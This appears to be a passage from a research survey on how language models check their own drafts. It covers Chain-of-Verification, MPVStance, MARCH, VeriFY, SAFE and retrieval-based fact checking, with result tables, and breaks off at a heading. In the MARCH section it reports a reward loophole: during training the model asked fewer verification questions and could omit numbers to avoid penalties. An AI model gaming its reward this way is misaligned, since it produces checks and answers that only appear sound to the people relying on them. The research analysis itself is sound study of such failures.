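| What biases does the draft contain? | It assumes a fault. | Which statements in the draft, if any, have no support in the tweet? |

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare open questions with yes/no questions, so it isn't known whether these changes would raise MPVStance's scores. Yes/no questions aren't always worse. Li and Chaturvedi compared CheckEval, which divides each criterion into several yes/no questions, with a judge that wrote out an analysis and then gave a score. For all three models, CheckEval had smaller gaps on news summaries but larger ones on conversations.

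Defining the criteria in more detail has a limited effect. Hu and colleagues tried five kinds of description, from little more than the criterion's name to a full scoring guide, and GPT-3.5 scored texts in almost the same way with all of them. The main exceptions were criteria with unusual names, such as "non-hallucination", where a definition helped. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that more detailed instructions tend to make a judge's scores more consistent across different prompts, although no model was acceptably consistent on every criterion. Both findings can be true, because a judge can score consistently and still confuse criteria such as grammar and truth.

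### When the questions are irrelevant

Zhang and colleagues also ran MPVStance with questions that had nothing to do with the task. For a text about renewable energy and climate change, the replacement question asked for the population of the country's capital city. (Their results tables label this test "w/o Unrelated Questions", but the text makes clear that they put unrelated questions in.) The scores below are F1 for the Mistral model, with SemEval-2016 averaged over its six targets:

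| Version | SemEval-2016 | VAST |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.2 | 83.1 |
| Without the multi-criteria checks | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| With unrelated questions | 75.8 | 75.7 |

Irrelevant questions lowered the score by about 6.5 points on SemEval-2016, while removing the checks lowered it by about 3.3. On VAST the drops were 7.4 and 1.6 points. Irrelevant questions also lowered the score more than removing the checks did on each of the six SemEval targets, so a single unusual target probably doesn't explain the result.

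This is probably because the later steps treat every answer as evidence, and none of them discards a bad question. A model that has to compare a judgement about a tweet with a population figure might report a conflict that doesn't exist, or the irrelevant material might distract it from the tweet when it chooses the final label. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Questions this bad should be rare in practice, so the test is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of the harm from ordinary leading questions. The comparison with "no checks" is a bit unclear, because the paper doesn't explain what the retrieval and revision steps work on without questions. Still, adding a weak criterion clearly has a downside. A designer could add a filter that checks, before the model answers a question, whether any possible answer would change the draft. If none would, the model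 can skip the question and avoid the calls for answering it and comparing the answer with the draft.

### Other ways to divide the check

A model can write criteria for each problem instead of using ones fixed in advance. In Yan, Zhu and colleagues' *Mirror* (2024), a model acting as the Navigator writes several directions for a problem, and a model acting as the Reasoner answers it under each one. The directions differ in what they draw attention to, rather than in the kind of error to look for. The method treats agreement among the answers as a sign of correctness.

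To test whether tailoring matters, Yan and colleagues compared these directions with one generic instruction, which told the model to read the question carefully, find the incorrect clues in its previous response and update it if necessary. The figures are accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects:

| Model | No direction | Generic direction | Tailored direction |
|---|---|---|---|
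| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Llama 13B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Tailored directions did best for every model, and the generic direction made Llama worse. Chain-of-Verification's fixed template also did worse than questions the model wrote for each case. These results support MPVStance's choice to fix the criteria but let the model word the questions.

The Navigator's directions can more or less give away the answer it has in mind. In one of Mirror's own examples, the model has to choose what makes demand for a product more sensitive to its price. Without directions, it wrongly chooses the option about there being few substitutes. One direction is then to consider factors such as "budget allocation", which points to the correct option, that the product takes up a large share of the consumer's budget. The MPVStance question similarly contains its own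 verdict on neutrality. Such a hint is fine when the Navigator is right, but when the Navigator is wrong, it pushes the Reasoner towards the wrong option. Agreement between the two is then weak evidence, because one prompted the other.

SelfCheck-Eval, also titled *SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025), divides the check by method, using a symbolic detector, a specialized detector and a contextual consistency detector. All three test for hallucination in general, and none is specific to logic or facts. The approach did well on biographies but poorly on mathematics, so using several methods did not by itself cover different kinds of error. A designer could divide the check by both method and kind of error, for example by using a calculator for arithmetic and a model for context.

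Kong, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-perspective consistency checking for large language model hallucination detection*, use "perspective" in yet another sense. Their method combines consistency scores from the queries and from the responses, with no outside documents. In one experiment, 94.7% of the answers were hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every answer would have been 94.7% accurate. They therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers passed. That detector would score only 50% on this measure. Their method beat a single consistency check by 2.3 percentage points in balanced accuracy. Its AUC was 0.832, meaning that it would rate a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer about 83% of the time.

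Consistency checks need no list of criteria, which makes them easy to apply to new subjects. But they detect errors only when the model's answers vary. If a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney however the user phrases the question, more checks of this kind won't expose the mistake.

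## Answering the questions without repeating the draft

A draft in a language model's prompt affects what the model predicts next. In most of the text that models learn from, later mentions of a fact agree with earlier ones, so a model is more likely to answer "Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital if its prompt already says "The capital of Australia is Sydney". It can give this answer even if it would have answered "Canberra" to the question alone.

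In blind checking, the checker answers the verification questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy the draft's errors. But a model checking its own draft this way still often makes the same mistake again from memory.

### Four versions of Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala and colleagues built four versions of their method to find out how much this separation matters. In all four, the model has the draft in its prompt when it writes the questions and when it rewrites the answer. The versions differ in what the model receives when it answers the questions, and in whether a separate step compares those answers with the draft:

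| Version | What the model receives when answering | Separate comparison step | Calls for n questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | The request, the draft, and all earlier questions and answers | No | 3 |
| Two-step | The full list of questions, without the draft | No | 4 |
| Factored | One question, without the draft or the other questions | No | n + 3 |
| Factor+revise | One question, without the draft or the other questions | Yes, one call per question | 2n + 3 |

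(The counts assume that the model writes all the questions in one call. For 20 questions, they come to 3, 4, 23 and 43.)

In the joint version, the model writes each question and answers it straight away, in one continuous text that begins with the draft. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt, but one answer can still influence the next. The factored version prevents this. Factor+revise adds a prompt with one fact from the draft, one question and its answer, and the model marks the fact as consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

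The 2023 experiments used Llama 65B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, so each prompt included a few worked examples. The results are weak evidence of how often current models are wrong, but they are still useful for comparing the versions.

The easier of two list tasks had 56 requests such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with the correct names taken from the public database Wikidata:

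| Version | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The two-step version more than doubled precision, mainly by removing wrong names. Over all 56 lists, the number of wrong names fell from about 165 to 38, but the number of correct names also fell, from about 33 to 21. Someone who wanted a long list of candidates to check might reasonably prefer the draft.

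The joint version had already removed two-thirds of the wrong names, so a checker can help even when it sees the draft. Hiding the draft removed about 17 more wrong names, but also removed about two right ones. The factored version, which separates the questions from each other, did not help further on this task. It left about six more wrong names than the two-step version, a difference that could easily be chance.

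According to the paper, checking works because narrow questions are easier. Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. If the check keeps roughly 70% of right names and removes roughly 70% of wrong ones, 0.59 right names per list become 0.41 and 2.95 wrong names become 0.89, for a precision of 0.32. This is close to the factored result, but partly by luck, because a wrong answer can still remove a wrong name. A model that gets Hillary Clinton's birthplace wrong will probably still name somewhere other than New York, and so remove her from a list of New Yorkers.

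At the same rates, the result is much worse for a good draft. If 90 of 100 names are right, this check removes 7 wrong names and 27 right ones. Precision still rises, from 0.90 to about 0.95, but most users would probably not want that trade. A stronger model would presumably write better drafts and also answer the verification questions better, so the net effect for current models depends on whether the drafts or the answers improve faster.

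For longer text, Dhuliawala and colleagues had the model write biographies and scored them with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that retrieved evidence supports. The last two columns are approximate, and come from multiplying the score by the number of claims:

| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
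| Joint | 60.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4 | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Switching from the joint to the factored method, which hides the draft and separates the questions, added 2.9 points. The explicit comparison added another 7.7 points and kept more of the supported claims. Hiding the draft therefore seems to be of limited use if the model has to detect conflicts while rewriting. This is a point in favor of MPVStance, which compares the draft with each answer in a separate step.

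Blinding also had a fairly small effect on a set of 418 questions with multi-part answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year. F1 was 0.39 for the draft, 0.46 for the joint version and 0.48 for the factored one.

### MPVStance is only partly blind

MPVStance's answering step resembles the factored version with retrieval added, except that its questions can bring in content from the draft. Three of the six questions Zhang and colleagues give for the climate tweet ask about the draft itself, so the answering call probably has to include at least part of it.

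Chain-of-Verification's questions usually reveal less. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" suggests that the draft mentioned Clinton, but not where the draft placed her birth.

A designer could make more of the checks blind by giving the checker everything a criterion requires except the draft's conclusion:

- Facts: the checker receives only the question, plus any retrieved documents.
- Reasoning: the checker receives the premises and works out what follows. For the clinic example, it would learn that every nurse knows first aid and that Maria does too, and then say what this implies about Maria's job, if anything.
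- Context: the checker receives the source text and interprets it afresh. For the tenant, that means the email without the summary. For stance detection, it means the tweet and the target without a label, as in B-CARE. (MPVStance's answering equation omits the tweet, which this check needs most.)

A checker that looks for contextual errors without seeing the draft may answer a slightly different question from the one that matters. For example, a fresh summary of the tenant's email might focus on the heating and never mention the lease, which would leave little to compare with the draft.

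The checker has to read the draft to judge some criteria, such as whether it is prejudiced, off-topic or too strongly worded, because these depend on the draft's own wording. The designer can still choose how to present the draft to the checker.

### Presenting the draft as someone else's text

A chat model receives a conversation in labeled parts, such as the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, tool results, and system instructions from the application's developer. Researchers can put the same wrong sentence in different parts and test whether the model corrects it.

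Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. In the simplest problems, the question might be what 1 + 1 is, followed by the claim that the answer is 3. The table has the share of cases in which the model still reached the right answer, averaged over 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering:

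| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own reply | Own reply, with "Wait" added after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1,313 school math problems with planted mistakes | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 448 math problems with mistakes from real model output | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Tsui summarizes the difference as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

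For the school math problems, the averages in the table give 1 − 0.18/0.88, or about 79%. The average over all the models and problem sets is 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors, but they often continued as if the errors were correct.

Tsui attributes this to training data. Most example answers in ordinary training collections are polished, and the typical one contains no word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" that might introduce a correction. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of them with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. On school math, its accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.36 when the error was in its own reply, but fell from 0.65 to 0.56 when the error was in the user's message. A small part of the narrowing between the two scores therefore came from the model doing worse in the easier condition.

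Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure overstates the problem's importance for current models.

The benefit was also much smaller for errors the models had made themselves. When Tsui collected such errors from three models with seven or eight billion parameters and moved them into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of problem. This makes sense, because a model's own errors often reflect something it doesn't know, whereas planted errors are usually ones it wouldn't have made. So relabeling a draft probably fixes at most about a tenth of real errors, at least for small models.

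Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a similar experiment with an explicit request to check. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. In one condition, they then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In four others, they also repeated the claim word for word outside that reasoning: as a user message, as a user message beginning with "Wait", as the output of a calculator, or as an entry in a "memory" section of the system instructions. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

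The label made a large difference to this measure. Llama-3.3-70B identified the error in none of 30 math problems when the claim was only in its own reasoning, but in 87% of them when the claim was also in memory. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53% to 93%. At least one of the four labels produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because repeating the claim inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning raised its rate only from 17% to 23%, while the memory label raised it to 70%.

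However, Chen and colleagues found no significant change in the final answers:

| Model | Identified the error (own reasoning → memory) | Right final answer (own reasoning → memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% → 70% | 77% → 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% → 87% | 70% → 57% |

The models had often worked out the right answer with no mention of the earlier mistake. The experiment used 30 problems per condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Llama's drop was four problems.

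These results seem to conflict with Tsui's, where moving the error greatly improved final answers. The likely explanation is that all of Chen and colleagues' conditions included a request to audit, while none of Tsui's did. If asking for a check already leads the model to recompute the answer, relabeling has less effect. Any procedure with a separate checking stage includes such a request, so I expect relabeling to improve its final answers less than it did in Tsui's experiments.

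Identifying the error still matters when the output of the check is a list of conflicts, as in MPVStance's comparison step. With Chain-of-Verification, Qwen2.5-72B identified the error in 10% of problems, compared with 30% for a plain request to audit in the same batch. Chain-of-Verification tends to replace an error without mentioning it, so its final answers were not necessarily worse.

A designer can easily present the draft as outside text by pasting it into a new prompt as an answer to review, instead of continuing the conversation in which the model wrote it. Similarly, Dhuliawala and colleagues' rewriting prompt introduces the model's own answers to the verification questions with the words "From another source".

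Labels like this can also make a model accept false claims too readily. Chen and colleagues planted wrong claims in problems that Qwen2.5-72B normally solved. The model adopted the claim in 83% of cases when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but in only 3% when it appeared in memory. Telling the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the memory figure to 70%. A rewriting prompt therefore shouldn't present the check answers as authoritative, because they may be wrong too.

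### MARCH: rewarding agreement with a blind checker

The methods so far change only the prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, instead use blind checking to train a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. One model plays three roles, each with its own prompt:

- The Solver reads the documents and writes the draft.
- The Proposer turns the draft's claims into questions, each paired with the answer that the draft gives.
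- The Checker answers the questions from the documents, without the draft or the paired answers.

In one of the paper's examples, the draft describes a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe and states that 78% of patients have a particular sleep disorder. The Proposer writes a question about what percentage of patients have the disorder and records 78 as the draft's answer. The Checker has to find the figure in the documents and cite the evidence, or reply that it can't answer. It answers several times, and the most common answer is used.

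The training signal is

R = 0 if every Checker answer matches the draft's answer, and −1 otherwise.

One mismatch out of twenty therefore lowers the reward as much as twenty mismatches would. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with higher rewards more likely, both for the Solver's drafts and for the Checker's answers. People don't have to supply correct answers, so training data is easy to collect. But the reward measures agreement, so if the Solver and the Checker misread a document in the same way, training reinforces the misreading.

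As built, MARCH checks only numbers. The Guadeloupe draft also includes the claims that patients don't respond to the drug levodopa and that the disease is associated with eating soursop, but MARCH generates no questions about them. An error in reasoning or context affects the reward only if it produces a wrong number.

Even so, the improvements extended to text in general. Across four tests, the average share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that were consistent with their documents rose from 55% to 75%. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a long document supports the response, the score rose from 57% to between 80% and 85%, depending on the training data. The real gains are probably somewhat smaller, because Li and colleagues saved many versions of the model during training and reported the one with the best average on the evaluation benchmarks.

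Training the Checker as well as the Solver improved accuracy. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, average accuracy rose from 19% to 29% when the training signal included only the Solver's drafts, and to 36% when it also included the Checker's answers. Li and colleagues did not train a version whose Checker could see the draft, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the draft from the Checker.

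The all-or-nothing reward gave an average score of 61.3, against 55.5 for a penalty proportional to the share of wrong claims. In a separate comparison, rewards of 0 and −1 gave 59.1, while rewards of 1 and 0 gave only 50.4. This second result is odd because the two schemes differ by a constant, so they rank every response identically. The gap of almost nine points suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of training, which also makes the 5.8-point advantage of the all-or-nothing reward less certain.

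The reward has a loophole, because asking fewer questions leaves fewer chances of a mismatch. The average number of questions did fall during training, and it fell faster when the Checker was learning too. Telling the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline. But the Solver could still earn a better reward by leaving numbers out of its drafts, which might make the answers less useful.

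Most of the computation happens during training, when every example requires a draft, a set of questions and several rounds of answers. Li and colleagues consider the added training time acceptable. Afterwards, the model can answer in a single call, without the Proposer or the Checker.

### VeriFY: learning from worked examples of checking

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train models on written examples of the whole checking process. Their method, VeriFY, builds each example from a trivia question in five steps:

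1. The model answers the question, which gives the draft.
2. A larger model writes a related question, for instance by rewording the original or asking about something that the draft implies.
3. The original model answers the related question without seeing the draft.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the related question and its answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question are consistent. If they are, the example ends with the answer. If not, it ends with the model declining to answer.

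Suppose the draft is "Sydney", the related question is where the Australian Parliament meets, and the model answers "Canberra" first to the related question and then to the original one. Its two answers to the original question conflict, so the example ends with the model declining to answer, even though its second answer was right. VeriFY can therefore remove wrong answers but isn't designed to correct them.

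Altinisik and colleagues keep an example only if the draft is right and the judgement is "consistent", or the draft is wrong and the judgement is "inconsistent". This requires a known correct answer for every training question, which MARCH does not need.

Training on these examples in the usual way would also teach the model to write "Sydney". To avoid this, VeriFY leaves wrong answers out of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

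L = −Σ log p(t | all earlier text)

Here t is a piece of text, p is the probability the model assigns to it, and the sum covers only the steps that contain no wrong answer. "Sydney" stays in the earlier text, so the model learns what to write after a mistake without learning to make it. A stricter version leaves out everything up to and including the last wrong answer.

The results below are for the stricter version on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The remaining percentage in each case is questions that the model declined:

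| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.5% → 55.5% | 40.8% → 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.0% → 74.7% | 22.0% → 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.9% → 75.8% | 14.8% → 9.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.8% → 70.9% | 23.1% → 7.2% |

Across all eight models tested, wrong answers fell by a third to three-quarters, and correct answers fell by 1 to 6 percentage points. A simpler approach, which trains a model to decline questions it previously got wrong, reduced Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also reduced its correct answers to 64.3%.

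Sampling several answers and declining to answer when they disagree needs no training and worked nearly as well as VeriFY for Gemma-2-9B, with 74.0% correct and 11.3% wrong. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced correct answers from 55.5% to 14.8%. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that small models can't reliably judge whether their own answers agree.

VeriFY hides the draft during checking only when creating the training examples. The trained model writes the draft, the related question and the later answers in one continuous response, so the draft stays in its context, as in the joint version of Chain-of-Verification. The method may still work because the training examples include many checks that contradict the draft, which are rare in ordinary text. Testing this would require training a second model on examples whose checks were written with the draft available, and the paper has no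 such comparison.

The examples also don't transfer well between families of models. Gemma-2-9B declined about 15% of questions after training on its own examples, but only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5-7B. This is plausible, since the Qwen examples reflect what Qwen doesn't know. Each new family therefore probably needs its own examples. Producing them in this case meant running the five steps on questions from a pool of 87,622, with larger models to write the questions and judge the answers. The trained model needs no extra calls, but responses take longer because it has to write out the check before each answer.

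## Checking against outside evidence

Even a checker that can't see the draft may repeat its errors from memory. Retrieval gives the checker documents to answer from instead.

### Where documents help

Documents are most useful for facts that the model doesn't know or only half remembers. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), retrieval improved answers to short factual questions. In one test, it did so mainly by supplying a single concrete item, such as a year or a name. Retrieval helped little with school math problems, which already contain what the solver needs. Occasionally a document supplied a useful fact, such as how many pints are in a gallon, but most of the retrieved text was redundant or off-topic.

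*Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also tested retrieval on math problems. The model did worse when it always retrieved documents than when it reasoned without them. When it could choose whether to search, it did best on the problems where it chose not to, perhaps because it searched mainly when a problem was hard.

The same should hold for checking an inference, such as the one about Maria. When checking for contextual errors, a document can show which deposit rules apply in Scotland, but not what the tenant meant by "if the heating worked".

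Detecting sarcasm depends mostly on reading the text, although an outside fact sometimes reveals it, such as a flood on the day someone praises the weather. *RAM-SD* (2026), a sarcasm detector, therefore retrieves similar texts, half labeled sarcastic and half labeled non-sarcastic, instead of factual documents. A model explains each label before the system judges the new text.

MPVStance runs a search for each of its eleven questions, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test which searches help. A designer could probably cut the searches to three by running them only for the factual, contextual and expert questions. Zhang and colleagues also list sarcasm and irony among the method's weaknesses.

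### From query to answer

A check with retrieval has four steps, and each can fail. The failures below are invented, for the tenant in Scotland who asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit:

| Step | What happens | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model or the software turns the verification question into a search. | The query leaves out "Scotland", so the results cover English law. |
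| Fetch | A search engine returns candidate passages. | The right page never uses the word "deposit", or the page it returns is out of date. |
| Select | The software picks the few passages that the checker will read. | The passage about exceptions ranks too low to be included. |
| Answer | The checker answers from those passages. | Two pages disagree, and the checker follows one without mentioning the other. |

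*R2VC* (2026) has a similar list of failures, which also includes fetching a page about a different person or thing with the same name.

Checking some claims requires evidence from several passages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Suppose one passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim may miss it. A follow-up search for Alder would find it, but the checker reads only a limited number of passages, and adding this one can displace another that is still needed.

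To find out which steps cause the errors, Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims through a fact-checking system built on a model with nine billion parameters. They first used small collections of the evidence that human annotators had relied on. One search found all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle, even though the model's prompt contained all the evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave no definite verdict in 15 of those 33 cases. In the other 18 it did, but the system's validation rules overturned the verdict.

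One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model read the right passage and concluded in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict, an error that better search would not have fixed. A validation rule found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search a realistic collection, either about 20 million Wikipedia passages or a full archive of web pages for each claim. Letting the model run additional searches didn't recover the loss, so the small-collection result doesn't show that search is solved. A designer should therefore save the passages behind each verdict, because the verdict alone doesn't show whether to fix the search or the checker.

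*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, points out that a check can't correct a claim if the evidence is missing from the collection. It also warns that a model required to cite evidence may attach an irrelevant passage to a claim.

### MPVStance without retrieval

Zhang and colleagues tested retrieval in two ways with the Mistral model. Removing the retrieval module lowered F1 on VAST by 1.5 points, from 83.1 to 81.6, and the average on SemEval-2016 by about 2 points. Removing only the documents lowered the VAST score by 0.8 points and the SemEval-2016 average by about 1.3.

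The paper defines only the version without documents, which deletes Dⱼ from the answering equation so that the model answers each verification question from the question alone. The paper describes the other version only as removing the module that brings in external knowledge. Since that causes a larger loss, this version presumably removes something besides the documents, perhaps the whole answering step, which the paper treats as part of retrieval. If so, slightly more than half of the loss comes from removing the documents, and the rest comes from not answering the verification questions at all.

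Removing the documents lowered the score by 1.0 to 1.5 points on each of the six SemEval-2016 targets, so their effect there is small but probably not due to chance. On VAST, the drop of 0.8 points amounts to about 24 of the 3,006 test labels, if F1 changes by roughly as much as accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't name the search engine or the document collection, and their appendix has no retrieval prompt, so nobody can repeat the test exactly or find out what kind of document helped.

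### When outside text makes stance detection worse

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave eight language models tweets about 12 targets from three collections, first alone and then with information about the target from Wikipedia or a web search. The table has the average change across the eight models, in points, calculated from their results:

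| Collection | Wikipedia: accuracy | Wikipedia: F1 | Web search: accuracy | Web search: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19-Stance | −5.7 | −6.3 | −8.5 | −10.0 |
| P-Stance (US politicians) | −5.3 | −1.1 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| SemEval-2016 (five of its targets) | −2.3 | −4.0 | −1.4 | −4.7 |

With Wikipedia text, accuracy fell for every model on every collection. F1 rose for four models on P-Stance, but this is probably an artifact of the scoring. P-Stance has only "favor" and "against" labels. If a model sometimes answers "none", "none" counts as a third label with an F1 of zero, which lowers the average by about a third. Outside text that stops these answers can therefore raise F1 even if more of the model's labels are wrong.

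Nguyen and Kim's explanation is that the models pick up the stance of the outside text. They measured this with a net adoption rate:

NAR = P(label = s, with the information) − P(label = s, without it)

Here, s is the stance the model assigns to the information itself. If a model labels an excerpt as favorable, and its share of "favor" labels rises from 40% to 46% when it is given the excerpt, the rate is 0.06. The average rate was positive in 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection, and the adopted labels were wrong more often than right.

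Deliberately slanted text lowered performance more. When Nguyen and Kim had a model rewrite the Wikipedia text to oppose the target, the F1 of Llama-3.2-3B on SemEval-2016 fell by 27.9 points. Performance still fell in most cases when they asked models to reason step by step and explicitly told them not to adopt the stance of the information. Training the models on examples that included outside information reduced the losses, but 25 of 48 trained versions in one setting still did worse with the information than without it.

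Both papers could be right, because they tested different uses of documents. Nguyen and Kim put the same text about the target directly into the prompt that asks for the label. MPVStance searches separately for each question, and only the answers reach the later steps. An answer such as "the tweet ranks the economy above climate change" contains less of a document's opinion than the document itself. The baselines also differ. Nguyen and Kim compare their method with a single-pass answer, while the MPVStance paper compares its method with the same long checking procedure without the documents.

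The choice of model may also matter. In Nguyen and Kim's tests, Wikipedia text lowered F1 on SemEval-2016 by 5.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The MPVStance experiments used both of these models and Mistral, but the retrieval tests used only Mistral, which Nguyen and Kim didn't test. Rerunning those retrieval tests with Llama and Qwen would be an easy way to check whether the model affects the result.

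The kind of text added to the prompt probably also matters. In *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of context to the prompts of four models. On SemEval-2016 tweets, a short description of the target raised F1 by an average of 5.1 points when the prompt had no worked examples. A description written for the particular tweet lowered it by an average of 2.2 points, though the effect varied widely between models. On three of the four collections, performance fell when the added context contained opinionated words.

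Many individual answers can change even when the average changes little. With the tweet-specific descriptions, one of the models corrected 17% of its SemEval-2016 labels and changed 14% from right to wrong. With plain descriptions of the target, it corrected 13% and changed 8% from right to wrong.

So neutral background seems to help and opinionated text seems to hurt. That would fit all three papers if MPVStance's answering step filters out some of the opinion, which nobody has tested. Beck and colleagues also had a model write the descriptions, so some of the benefit of "outside" information may not require a search. For stance detection, it would be sensible to keep raw documents out of the prompt that chooses the label, and to measure whether they help before paying for the searches.

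### SAFE: checking each step against passages

The methods so far check a finished draft. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, check each step while the model is still reasoning. Their questions require facts from several passages, and each comes with ten passages, some of them irrelevant. For the country where Acme's founder was born, the model would write one link at a time:

1. (Acme, founder, Mira)
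2. (Mira, birthplace, Alder)
3. (Alder, country, France)

After each link, a separate verifier computes

(y, d, g) = F(q, P, s₁, …, sₜ)

where q is the question, P is the set of passages, and s₁ to sₜ are the links so far. The output y marks the latest link as valid or names a type of error, d explains the problem, and g is advice on fixing it. If the model had written "Lyon" as Mira's birthplace, the verifier should report that no passage supports this and direct the model back to the passage about Mira. The model then rewrites the link before Lyon can affect the next one.

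The types of error are similar to criteria and cover links that don't connect, names or relations that the passages don't support, wrong relations between the right names, and a wrong final answer. Removing any one of the first three types from the verifier's training lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on the type and the model. The MPVStance paper has no comparable test of individual criteria.

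The main results are percentages of correct answers:

| Who checks each step | Average of five smaller models | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.7 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| The same model | 75.2 | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| SAFE's verifier | 85.6 | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Self-verification lowered accuracy for four of the five smaller models and both larger ones, even though the passages were available, so good evidence evidently isn't enough if the model uses it badly.

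The gap between self-verification and SAFE may partly reflect training, so it doesn't isolate the value of a separate checker. SAFE's verifier, a version of Qwen3-8B, had trained on about 11,500 examples of valid and invalid steps made from the same three question collections, while the self-verifying models had no such training. The gains for the two larger models are also uncertain because each test had only 300 questions, so a 3-point difference is about nine questions.

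The advice in g contributed more to accuracy than the explanations did. For Gemma 3 12B, accuracy was 81.9% with explanations alone, 85.5% with advice alone and 86.2% with both. Asking for a specific correction in every MPVStance comparison prompt might therefore be an easy way to improve accuracy, at least when the checker is reliable.

Kwon and colleagues also removed one necessary passage from each question and trained the verifier to recognize the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. The first figure is low by design because the passage was missing, but the result suggests that a trained checker can often tell when it needs more evidence and search for it.

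### When sources disagree

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, built a system that searches for evidence against a claim as well as for it. A model writes a negated version of the claim, and the system searches Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of biomedical papers) and Google with both versions. It merges the best sentences from the three sources, and a language model gives a verdict on the claim.

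Searching for the negated claim usually helped a little. For Llama 70B with Google results, it raised accuracy on scientific claims from 55.0% to 60.7%. But the negated claim doesn't always contradict the original. For example, "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" became "95% of perinatal mortality is not due to low birth weight", which means the same thing, so a search for it will find little opposing evidence except by luck.

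Merging the sources had mixed results. For Llama 405B, it raised accuracy on a set of controversial claims from 44.4% with Google alone to 57.4%. On LIAR, a set of political claims, it lowered accuracy for all five models by 9 to 12 points compared with Google alone. Google was by far the best source for LIAR, so Wikipedia and PubMed probably added mostly irrelevant text.

The system also reports disagreement. It gets a verdict from each source separately, along with the model's confidence:

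confidence = log p(chosen label)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to its verdict. A user can then see, for example, that the Google evidence supports a claim while the Wikipedia evidence doesn't. This is more useful than a merged verdict when the sources differ in quality, as they did on LIAR. The models were more confident when the sources agreed, but Biswas and Uzuner compare agreement with confidence rather than with accuracy. Three sources that repeat the same mistake would also agree.

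### Checkers that trust the tool too much

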